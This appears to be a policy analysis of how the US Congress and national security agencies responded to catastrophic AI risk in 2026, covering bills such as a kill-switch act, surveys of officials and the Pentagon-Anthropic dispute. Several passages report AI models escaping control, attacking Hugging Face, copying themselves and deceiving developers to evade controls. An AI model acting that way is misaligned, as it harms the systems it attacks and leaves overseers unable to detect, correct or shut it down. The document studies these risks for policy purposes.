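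Tokuda and Johnson were both responding to the witness Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who had helped write the 2024 Gladstone summary about an extinction-level threat. Beall was a witness again in April 2026, when a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on AI and American power. This time he warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress ignored national security concerns, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report republished by Congressman Dave Min's office. The people who brief Congress evidently find both arguments useful, and some of what members say about humanity may depend on which one they have just heard.

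At the roundtable, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether the AI race meant "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, said he did not think AI would kill us. But he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously because people needed to know much more about how the models work. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would act before "the house is on fire".

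Other members' worries included fake pornography, federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, and the energy that data centers use. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that an overly cautious model might refuse orders on moral grounds and stop American forces from carrying out lethal attacks. Preventing that would call for nearly the opposite of the safeguards Crane's question suggests.

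### An attempt to score every member

Hearings draw the members who are already interested in AI. In January 2026, in a project that cost a few hundred dollars, an analyst tried to cover all of Congress by having Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 search the web for every member's public statements on AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored each member on three questions: how seriously they took artificial general intelligence, how much they worried about a danger to humanity and not just to the United States, and how far competition with China drove their views. The analyst plotted the scores against a standard measure of how liberal or conservative each member is.

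Claude found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members. Roughly 20 members, about one in 25, took general AI seriously, and they were split about evenly between the parties. The parties differed more in what they feared. The analyst named 21 members, ten of them Republicans, and judged that six of the ten cared only or mostly about losing to China. The analyst judged the same of only one of the 11 others, Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat. Most of the members with the highest scores for concern about humanity were Democrats. Members of both parties brought up China constantly, but the most conservative members were more likely to talk only about China.

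The numbers are rough. One AI model graded another's research, and the analyst checked only some of the scores by hand. The evidence for some members on the list is thin. For Dan Crenshaw of Texas, it was a 2023 podcast with a well-known safety advocate, and for Eric Burlison of Missouri, it was a statement that AI is one of the century's most consequential technologies. The Democratic lean depends on a few people at one end of a plot that otherwise seems to show no pattern. The method also counts only public statements, so it misses members who worry in private.

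The study also predates Claude Mythos and the summer's hacks. The list omits Crane and several members who later wrote or promoted major AI bills. The study is best read as a record of how little Congress had said before the crises of 2026.

The individual quotes are more reliable than the averages. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist who was using neural networks in the 1990s, worried because so many living things have evolved to deceive. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who enrolled in a machine learning master's program in his seventies, argued that Congress could not ignore even a one-in-a-thousand chance of humanity's end. Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, said that humankind might have been better off never discovering AI, but that it was too late to undo the discovery and the race had begun. He accepted both of the competing stories in Nathan Sears's theory and based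 his policy on the one about the rival.

### Letters after the summer's hacks

The number of members of Congress writing about loss of control grew quickly after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. On August 10, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), 19 House Democrats in all, asked Speaker Mike Johnson to hold immediate public hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. They called advanced models a risk to "the safety and security of the American people", mentioned hospitals and banks, and then discussed job losses. In September, Greg Casar of Texas co-sponsored a bill whose lead author spoke of "the future of humanity".

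A September 16 letter to House leaders, led by Lori Trahan of Massachusetts and Beyer, shows the same difference. The press release from Trahan's office, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), cited warnings about "existential risks", but the seven Democrats and three Republicans who signed the letter asked for action because of "economic and national security". Their choice of words was sensible because they were writing to a Republican speaker who thought the talk of extinction was overblown. Counting how often members mention threats to humanity in formal letters would therefore probably understate how many of them are worried about those threats.

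Schiff (2026), a California Democrat, wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that he had been hearing about "the existential threat to humankind for years" and was not sure everyone in Congress had. Hawley sent Altman 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack and called OpenAI's test "reckless", according to LaCasse (2026) in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

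### Five proposals

By mid-September, members of Congress had proposed five main ways to deal with catastrophic AI risk.

| Sponsors | Danger named | Who is protected | Main duty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley (R) and Blumenthal (D) | Serious AI incidents, including loss of control | The American public | Put advanced models through an Energy Department testing program | No floor vote |
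| Jay Obernolte (R) and Trahan (D), FRONTIER Act | At least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Americans, along with US leadership in AI | Publish a safety framework, undergo audits, report incidents | In committee since July; Trahan has revised it |
| Ted Lieu (D) and Nathaniel Moran (R), AI Kill Switch Act | Models that "go rogue" or resist people | The public; no country singled out | Keep the ability to shut a model down, and do so when ordered | No floor vote |
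| Bernie Sanders (I) and Casar (D) | AI smarter than any human and beyond control | Americans and "people throughout the world" | Pause advanced development and never build superintelligence | No floor vote |
| John Thune (R), Amy Klobuchar (D) and Ted Cruz (R) | "Risks posed by AI systems" | Not stated | Probably a duty of care, with government power to block unsafe models | Talks stalled in September |

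At least the first four bills include loss of control, a large change from the Romney group's framework two years earlier. The sponsors seek to protect different people from it, and only Sanders and Casar made protecting the rest of the world part of their purpose.

Describing his bill, Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it" (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). The bill, which he and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, was stricter than that description suggests. It would have required developers to take part in the tests and barred them from releasing an advanced model if they did not. Trump's June order, by contrast, made its tests voluntary. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the two senators pressed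 their leaders for a vote in September 2026.

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed definitions. Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept a bill that overrode state AI laws. LawAI, a legal research group, reports that Trahan said Mythos's hacking abilities led her to support such a bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party.

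The bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the general threshold in Biden's order, and its heaviest duties apply only to companies that spend at least $10 billion on AI over three years. According to Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), a catastrophic risk can arise in three ways:

1. A model gives someone help, not otherwise publicly available, with a biological, chemical, nuclear, radiological or cyber weapon.
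2. A model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
3. A model evades the control of its developer or user.

Biden's executive order mentioned evasion of control in one clause of a definition, while this bill would require developers to report it. Large developers would have to report catastrophic risks that arise while they use a model internally. Any frontier developer would have to report a model that deceived it to get around its controls. If the danger were imminent, the commerce secretary could suspend development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days on a full one. The bill would have covered the summer's incidents. Developers could challenge an order in court. The June export letter made that hard because it gave no details.

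The bill's weakest part is its standard for acceptable risk, which has outside reviewers ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Regulators judge drugs and bridges this way, and it works for accidents that a country can recover from. It works badly for extinction, because a company can always describe benefits large enough to outweigh a small chance of it, and nobody knows how to check either number. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte said the bill would "protect Americans from catastrophic risk" and keep the United States the global leader in AI, but he did not say which goal should take priority if the two conflicted.

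Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote a simpler bill. It would require companies to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models, which no existing law required. The Department of Homeland Security could order companies to use that ability in an emergency. Officials could begin with a slowdown and move to a full shutdown, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). Companies without a kill switch would face penalties of up to $2 million a day, and those that ignored an order up to $20 million a day, according to *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026).

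A switch helps only if somebody knows to use it. Casar and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's model had reportedly roamed the internet undetected for days, and that Anthropic had missed its own models' intrusions for months. A developer also could not shut off copies that a model had made of itself on other computers. The bill's incident-reporting rule helps a little with detection but does nothing about such copies. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, announced a Senate kill-switch bill in September, but senators told Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, that none of the AI bills was advancing.

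Among these sponsors, only Sanders, the Vermont independent, asked for a clear sacrifice. He wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence, which he defined as a mind smarter than any human and able to operate "independently beyond our control". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* calls him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. The bill the sponsors unveiled on September 23 included a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

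The usual objection to a pause is that China would go ahead anyway. Sanders's bill would partly address this by directing the government to work with other countries to prevent superintelligence everywhere. But he wanted the American pause to begin immediately, before any such agreement existed, so for some time the United States would be relying on its lead over China being large enough. A definition of superintelligence based on surpassing every human is also hard to enforce, because regulators would have to recognize such a system before anyone had built one.

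The Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz bill had the best chance of passing, because Thune, a South Dakota Republican, was majority leader and Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee. LaCasse reports that, according to people who knew of the talks, the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who had warned of extinction. But when Klobuchar described the bill publicly, she promised "commonsense guardrails" and did not mention extinction. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Senate negotiators, very likely of this bill, that would have imposed a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws.

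Thune told reporters on September 15 that this was the "right approach" but that he would have to see whether it got any traction. His party's senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their lunch that day, according to Roll Call. The next day, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance to act before the midterm elections as "essentially shut". By September 29 the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). A warning of extinction had led Senate leaders to start negotiating, but they did not produce a bill within three weeks.

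### The 99–1 vote

Congress's most lopsided vote on AI regulation was about preemption, meaning a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI rules for ten years. In the Senate, Cruz made the ban a condition of receiving federal broadband money. Transformer reported that by late June the condition seemed likely to apply only to a new $500 million fund, which would have made it cheaper for California or New York to regulate anyway.

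Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had negotiated a shorter ban with Cruz, then abandoned the deal. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the provision. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep it.

The vote left states free to pass laws on catastrophic risk, as California and New York later did, but it is very weak evidence of what senators thought about extinction. They were deciding who may regulate AI, and many who voted to protect the states' power did so for other reasons. Blackburn cared about children online and about musicians whose voices AI can copy. Several Republicans objected to the federal government overruling the states on almost anything. The margin also overstates opposition to the provision, because Cruz himself voted to remove it once it was sure to lose. The vote is good evidence that senators did not want to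 be seen shielding AI companies from every state rule.

It did change what later bills could include. The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own rules on audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk, and it lost support from some Democrats and safety advocates as a result. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard. A single national rule would spare companies from conflicting audits, but a state that gives up its law for a weak federal one may have no other protection.

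### "We will lose our edge to China"

Speaker Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, made the main case against a slowdown at a press conference on September 15. He said the industry's fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated. He said companies could "self-police" and slow down if they wanted to, but that the country could not have a moratorium on AI development "because then we will lose our edge to China".

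Johnson's point about China is still a strong argument against a pause by the United States alone, as it was when Trump made it. It is much weaker against most of the bills before Johnson, because a testing program or a shutdown switch is not a moratorium. His point about self-policing also conflicts with his point about China. He thinks the United States can't slow down alone because China would not. An AI company that slows down alone has the same problem with its competitors, which is why Altman and Amodei had asked for government help. A rule binding all American companies would solve the problem among them, but the problem with China would remain.

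Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the September recess until Congress had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Tillis, a fellow Republican who had cast the lone vote for the moratorium on state AI laws, rejected Trump's description of the danger as a hoax. He still wanted the industry to write its own rules first, with Congress perhaps making some of them law later.

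Congress has been quicker to investigate when China is involved. On November 20 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, that use cheap Chinese models with downloadable weights. According to The Record, the chairs called this a security risk and wanted to keep the models out of federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure. They also wanted to build up American open models, which would reduce dependence on China but would not address the danger that a terrorist could download a capable open model from either country.

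In the first week of December, members of both parties in the House and the Senate asked Jensen Huang of Nvidia whether the company's chips had reached China through a firm called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) predicts more hearings and possibly subpoenas. Stopping the flow of chips may well make everyone safer if it gives the leading country time to work on controlling AI. But members ask Huang the same questions whether they want that time for safety or to get further ahead.

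Congress did put a safeguard on nuclear weapons into law. Congress declared in the defense policy act that Biden signed in December 2024 that the use of AI should not compromise the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The declaration protects people far beyond the United States, because a launch by machine could kill people everywhere. It was also easy to agree on because it repeated existing American policy, created no penalty, and placed no requirements on AI companies.

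### After the midterms

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026 and will take control in January. Hickok and Rotenberg write that in exit polls, more than half of voters rated AI and data centers as at least a major influence on their votes for Congress. The question combined the two subjects, so the polls don't distinguish voters angry about electricity bills from those afraid of extinction.

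AI then became an issue in the race to lead the Senate. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland is challenging Schumer, and on November 19 John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both men to ask for their plans (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He asked them to create a select committee on AI and to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement. He wanted to keep AI from advancing "beyond our ability to control" it. He also told them that Democrats had a two-year "audition" before the next presidential election, and that the committee would help voters see them as the party to trust on AI. Senators can have this electoral motive and still believe the danger is real, and it may keep their attention on AI after the memory of the summer's hacks fades.

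Van Hollen's AI plan covers mandatory independent evaluations of leading AI companies, liability for the harm they cause, a bipartisan joint committee, stronger export controls, and the cost of data centers, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle* (Giella, 2026). In the House, Foster and Lieu have been pushing for a select committee with subpoena power. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, is reportedly open to it, but Democrats on the committees that already oversee AI may not want to share their authority.

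The bills have also become stronger. Beyer, Sara Jacobs of California and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block models that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further in one respect by requiring federal approval before any release of an advanced model. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws.

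Hashim and colleagues single out a provision of the SAFE AI Act that no earlier bill had. It would let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models gain abilities, or what goes into building them, and to keep people meaningfully in charge. In effect, CAISI could forbid fully automated AI research. This is close to the slower pace that Amodei had asked for in September and that Trump's accord left out. It is also the first bill with a Republican sponsor that would let the government slow American AI development somewhat because of the technology itself. The sponsors do not all describe it that way. Beyer called the outline a roadmap to a safer future "for the country and the world", while Jacobs spoke of "Americans' safety" in the same press release (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

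The act would let CAISI slow companies down but would not require it to, and CAISI might never do so under a president who opposes slowing down. Most of the act would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it on the day the new members arrive in January 2027, those parts would take effect in July 2028.

The SAFE AI Act will not pass soon. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were still debating how to proceed. The bill expires when this Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold as many as 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes that most bills need there. Trump could veto any bill that passed, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, including 11 Republican senators if Democrats held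 56 seats. The act has one Republican sponsor, who is in the House.

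## What national security officials think and what their agencies do

Unlike members of Congress, officials in the Pentagon, the State Department and the intelligence agencies seldom state their views on AI in public, so the best evidence of what they think is a confidential survey. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 people for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a nonprofit research organization, and reported the results in *AI and the Future of National Security*.

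IST sent 350 survey invitations and accepted responses from April 30 to July 15, 2026. Of the 111 people who responded, 87 percent worked or had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors of the National Security Council. Among those with government experience, 47 percent had served in the Defense Department, 36 percent in the State Department and 21 percent in the intelligence agencies.

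IST asked respondents to rank the three greatest threats that AI poses to US national security. Misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, was in the top three for 72 percent of them, and automated disinformation for 51 percent. Two other threats tied at 39 percent: security flaws in AI systems, and people gradually ceding agency to AI. The latter is a slow kind of loss of control in which people stop making the decisions, without any machine rebelling. One respondent worried about "what human skills atrophied" in the process.

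About 63 percent of them expected artificial general intelligence by 2032, and 80 percent by 2035. The median forecast for superintelligence was 2038, though 20 people said it would never come. Their answers on the gravest risks follow.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33 percent; the middle half of answers ran from 15 to 75 percent |
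| Chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing over 10 million people by 2050 | 26 percent of respondents said 10 percent or more |
| Chance that AI causes human extinction within 50 years | Most respondents said below 1 percent |
| Highest chance of catastrophe worth accepting for AI leadership | 35 percent said below 1 percent; 26 percent said 5 percent or more; 24 percent were too uncertain to say |

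The first and third rows seem to conflict, since a one-in-three chance of losing control seems to imply a sizable chance of extinction. They are consistent if respondents expected most losses of control to be limited. A program that escapes from a test and gets into other companies' computers is outside human control, but it need not kill anyone. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), describes a graver scenario, in which people have "no way to regain" control. If respondents had that in mind, many of them must have thought that humanity could live alongside AI it did not control. The press release also misreports the 33 percent as the share of respondents who expected a loss of control, when it is the median probability they gave.

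Respondents also disagreed deeply. Their answers clustered toward the two ends of the range, so relatively few people thought the chance was near the median of about one in three. "Below 1 percent" is also a wide category for extinction. It includes both someone who thinks the chance is one in 200 and someone who thinks it is one in a million, and those two people should want very different policies.

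### The 61 percent

IST put the most emphasis on a comparison of each respondent's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe with the highest chance that person thought society should accept in return for leading in AI. For 61 percent of respondents, the estimate was at or above that limit.

Only 56 people gave usable answers to both questions. Based on the published percentages, about 25 of them placed the risk in a higher range than their limit, nine placed both in the same range, and 22 placed the risk in a lower range. The 61 percent is therefore 34 people, or 31 percent of everyone who took the survey. The nine may not all have thought the risk reached their limit, because the ranges are wide. Someone who put the risk at 1 percent and the limit at 4 percent could still count as "at or above" the limit.

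Without those nine, the split is nearly even, at 25 to 22. Many experienced people still think their country is running a risk it shouldn't, but these numbers don't support the claim in the survey's foreword that "a majority of respondents" hold this view. Declining to name a limit also doesn't show that a respondent is unworried, since a person can reasonably fear a danger without knowing how to put a number on the acceptable amount.

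At the other end, 12 percent of respondents would accept a chance of 20 percent or higher. They seem to have considered the possibility of more than ten million deaths and decided that AI leadership was worth the risk.

### Who answered, who paid, and when

IST found its respondents through professional networks and asked them to suggest others. A convenience sample like this can show that some senior people hold certain views, but not how common those views are. About 85 percent of respondents worked on the risks and opportunities of AI as part of their jobs, and 55 percent gave technology or technology policy as a main area of expertise. Officials who don't work on AI, such as an Army logistics officer or a State Department specialist on Peru, would probably have answered differently.

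The result could depend heavily on who replied. If 26 percent of 111 people gave a catastrophe at least a 10 percent chance, that is about 29 people. If everyone who ignored the invitation thought the danger negligible, the share would fall to about 8 percent of those invited. The true share for the people on IST's list is probably between 8 and 26 percent, and nobody knows the share for national security officials as a whole.

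The Future of Life Institute paid for the survey. It organized the 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause, and in October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. IST says its authors alone are responsible for the analysis. The Forecasting Research Institute, which specializes in collecting expert predictions, helped with the design. I doubt the money changed the answers much, since most respondents put the chance of extinction below 1 percent, a finding that a campaign against superintelligence would be unlikely to want. The funding may have had more influence on which questions IST asked and which results it put first.

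IST opened the survey a few weeks after Anthropic revealed what Claude Mythos could do to computer security, which probably led respondents to rank hacking higher. It closed the survey six days before OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili warning readers to keep this timing in mind. In an optional section on cybersecurity, 42 people said how confident they were that operators could regain control of an AI system that went beyond its intended limits online. None was highly confident, and 48 percent said it depended entirely on how the system was built. They answered before they had a public example to go on, so the survey is best read as a record of opinion just before the summer's incidents. A repeat today would probably find more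 worry.

### What the intelligence agencies told Congress

Every spring the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) gives Congress an unclassified list of threats, written on behalf of all the intelligence agencies. The passages on AI have changed a good deal in three years.

ODNI (2024) discussed AI under "disruptive technology". It expected AI to have large economic effects and listed unintended ones, including deepfakes, computer viruses and new chemical weapons designed with AI. It also judged that AI and biotechnology were spreading too fast for companies and governments to shape norms on civil liberties, privacy and ethics. Taylor (2024) highlighted this point for science-policy readers in *Threat of Novel Tech Featured in Annual US Intelligence Report*. ODNI (2025) discussed AI in its chapter on China. It judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to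 replace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030, and that the Chinese military probably planned to use language models to create fake news and support attacks on computer networks.

In March 2026, ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) gave AI its own section. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes this as a move from treating AI as a supporting capability to treating it as a central source of power and risk. The section addresses loss of control directly, stating that it is "essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines". The next paragraph discusses the "first-mover advantage" that comes with leading in AI and ends with China.

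The sentence about control uses new language for the agencies, but they offer very little analysis to support it. The same analysts estimate that the number of missiles able to threaten the United States will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, but they give no probability, date or early warning signs for loss of control. They say people should carefully engineer out the risks of autonomy before military and intelligence agencies deploy AI widely, but they don't say who should check that this has been done.

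When Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, presented the assessment to the Senate, she said that people must stay in control of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people" (Gabbard, 2026). This frames loss of control as a national security issue, since the people in danger are Americans.

The scope of the assessments explains some of this. By law, ODNI must report threats to the national security of the United States, and in 2026 its analysts concentrated on the coming year. An analyst who expected to lose control of AI in 2033 and feared for everyone on Earth would have trouble including either concern. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) reported that the discussion of AI in disinformation and election interference, prominent in 2024, had nearly vanished. The survey's respondents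 ranked automated disinformation as their second-greatest worry, but the administration had been dismantling programs against misinformation in the meantime. The assessments therefore partly reflect what the current president wants to hear about.

### Speed at the Pentagon

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a six-page strategy to make the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). He ordered seven projects to lead the effort, including one to develop AI agents that help run battles, from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", the steps between finding a target and striking it. This was the Pentagon's third such strategy in four years, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026).

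He ranked the dangers more openly than before. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he told commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Hegseth did not define the last word, and he may have meant the alignment of AI models or, as often in a large bureaucracy, agreement among offices. His other instructions matter more. He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate when these slow things down. He created a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He also wanted soldiers to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to find out how the models behave in a war. Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* concludes that officials now see safeguards as liabilities.

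Hegseth has a case, because soldiers can die when their side adopts a technology too late, no AI system will ever be perfectly aligned, and use in the field reveals faults that laboratories miss. Armies have often learned this way, but it works only for faults that people notice and survive. An exercise will reveal that a targeting program misidentifies trucks, but it may not reveal the flaw in a system that behaves well until it has wide access to military networks. Hegseth also didn't make clear how badly aligned a system would have to be before the Pentagon should wait.

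In IST's survey, 62 percent of respondents ranked the possibility that AI would drive decisions faster than human commanders could follow among their top three risks of military AI. In the foreword, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's first AI center, and Philip Reiner, IST's chief executive, wrote that military algorithms fail where data is poor, testing falls short and "the stakes are highest".

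In June 2026 Trump signed a national security directive on AI that told the Pentagon to bring frontier models to soldiers and intelligence analysts faster, and to rewrite Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. That policy, which dates from 2012, allows such weapons but requires designs that leave commanders appropriate human judgment over the use of force. It also requires senior officials to review many of them before the military builds or fields them. The rewrite could make these rules stricter, but I expect it to loosen them, because Trump ordered faster adoption in the same document. Biden's October 2024 memorandum had also urged the agencies to adopt AI quickly, but it included a list of forbidden uses.

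### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Hegseth's strategy also called for models free of any company policy that might limit lawful military uses, and he gave officials 180 days to put the phrase "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services. This instruction led to the administration's best-known fight with an AI company. Anthropic, already a Pentagon supplier, insisted on keeping its bans on military use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans.

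The talks broke down early in 2026. The Pentagon then named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which means the rest of the defense industry is supposed to avoid its products.

Dario Amodei gave a different reason for each limit. He argued that current models were not reliable enough for weapons that choose and attack targets without a person involved, but he did not claim that such weapons would always be wrong. He justified the limit on surveillance by arguing that the law had fallen behind the technology. A government can lawfully buy or collect many scattered, harmless facts about a person, and AI can now assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Among the national security practitioners who responded to IST, 87 percent said that AI can infer sensitive information from open sources. If they are right, requiring surveillance to be lawful protects people much less than it seems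 to.

Pentagon officials replied that they did not want to spy illegally on Americans or let weapons operate without human involvement. They objected to a contractor deciding the matter, because nobody elected Amodei to do what voters chose the president and Congress to do, and because a commander cannot stop mid-operation to ask whether a supplier approves. This is a serious argument, and it does not depend on trusting Hegseth, since the next company to impose conditions on the military might impose much worse ones.

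I find the argument persuasive as a reason to buy from someone else, but it is a poor reason to declare the company a danger to the supply chain. The Pentagon had other suppliers it could use if it disliked the company's terms. Officials who applied the label were also warning every other AI developer that they might be penalized for asking for limits.

The courts have split. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear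 the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The majority's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic, because every developer that updates its models can influence them. A customer at war has good reason to fear that a supplier might switch something off, but the ability to update a model also lets its developer repair it if it turns out to be dangerous. If the government treats that ability as a defect, companies will have a reason to give it up in the models they sell to the military.

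The dispute concerned what people may do with AI, so it reveals little about how officials regard extinction. It does show where practitioners disagree. In the survey, 96 percent said a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but only 56 percent would forbid lethal autonomy without human authorization, and 52 percent would forbid AI in mass surveillance. Congress has also moved first on nuclear weapons. Kirsten Gillibrand, Elissa Slotkin and a bipartisan House group all introduced bills to write limits like Anthropic's into law. In July the Senate Armed Services Committee approved only the easiest one, a ban on letting AI decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and left out Gillibrand's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting.

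### A request to pause

*The New York Times* reported in early December 2026 that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that protect the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps bank transfers, private messages and software updates safe from outsiders. The companies told the government before publishing their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) on December 5. In it, they named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said that the public faced no immediate threat. The *Financial Times* reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

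On December 2 the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to "post-quantum" standards, codes meant to resist a future quantum computer. The government had been preparing these standards for years, and the companies say that the new weaknesses do not affect them. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after the Americans briefed it, confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

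The companies did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings, were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, and would finish their own switch to the new standards in the first half of 2027.

It is hard to tell whom the NSA was trying to protect, because it both defends the government's communications and breaks other countries' codes. Keeping the discovery within a small American circle would serve both purposes. A pause would protect everyone who relies on the weak algorithms, including people in China, and it would also preserve a secret the agency might use. The briefing for Britain and the public warning to change codes suggest that defense was at least a large part of the motive, since an agency that only wanted to exploit the flaw would have kept quiet.

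In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), Shafi Goldwasser, one of the founders of modern cryptography, argued against slowing the research. She wanted careful disclosure but thought nobody could assume such discoveries would stay inside one country or a few laboratories. I think she is right about codes, because a replacement exists and defenders who find a weakness early can repair it before an enemy finds it. Her argument is less convincing for dangers that nobody knows how to fix, because finding them early may only spread them sooner.

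The episode also shows how quickly an official forecast can become outdated. In March, ODNI's analysts discussed the threat to encryption in their section on quantum computers and noted that no country had yet built one powerful enough to break it. Less than nine months later, AI had found weaknesses in existing codes through mathematics alone.

### Why the worry has not become policy

The agencies' actions match the survey respondents' views to some extent. Both put misuse first. In an optional section, 70 percent of 25 weapons specialists expected AI to raise the risk of biological weapons meaningfully within three years, according to IST's press release. The government already tests models for hacking and has promised stricter screening of synthetic DNA. Nearly all respondents agree with existing policy on nuclear launch. The gap between views and action is widest on loss of control, for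 which the typical estimate was one in three and the agencies have mostly just issued statements.

The NSA could act in the cryptography case apparently because guarding codes is its job, mathematicians could check the discovery, and replacement standards were ready. No agency has a similar responsibility for loss of control of AI. Intelligence agencies mainly watch foreigners, but an American model is most likely to escape first from an American company's computers, which the Commerce Department's testers can inspect only if the company lets them. Years earlier, officials had told Gladstone AI's founders that another team was responsible for the risks.

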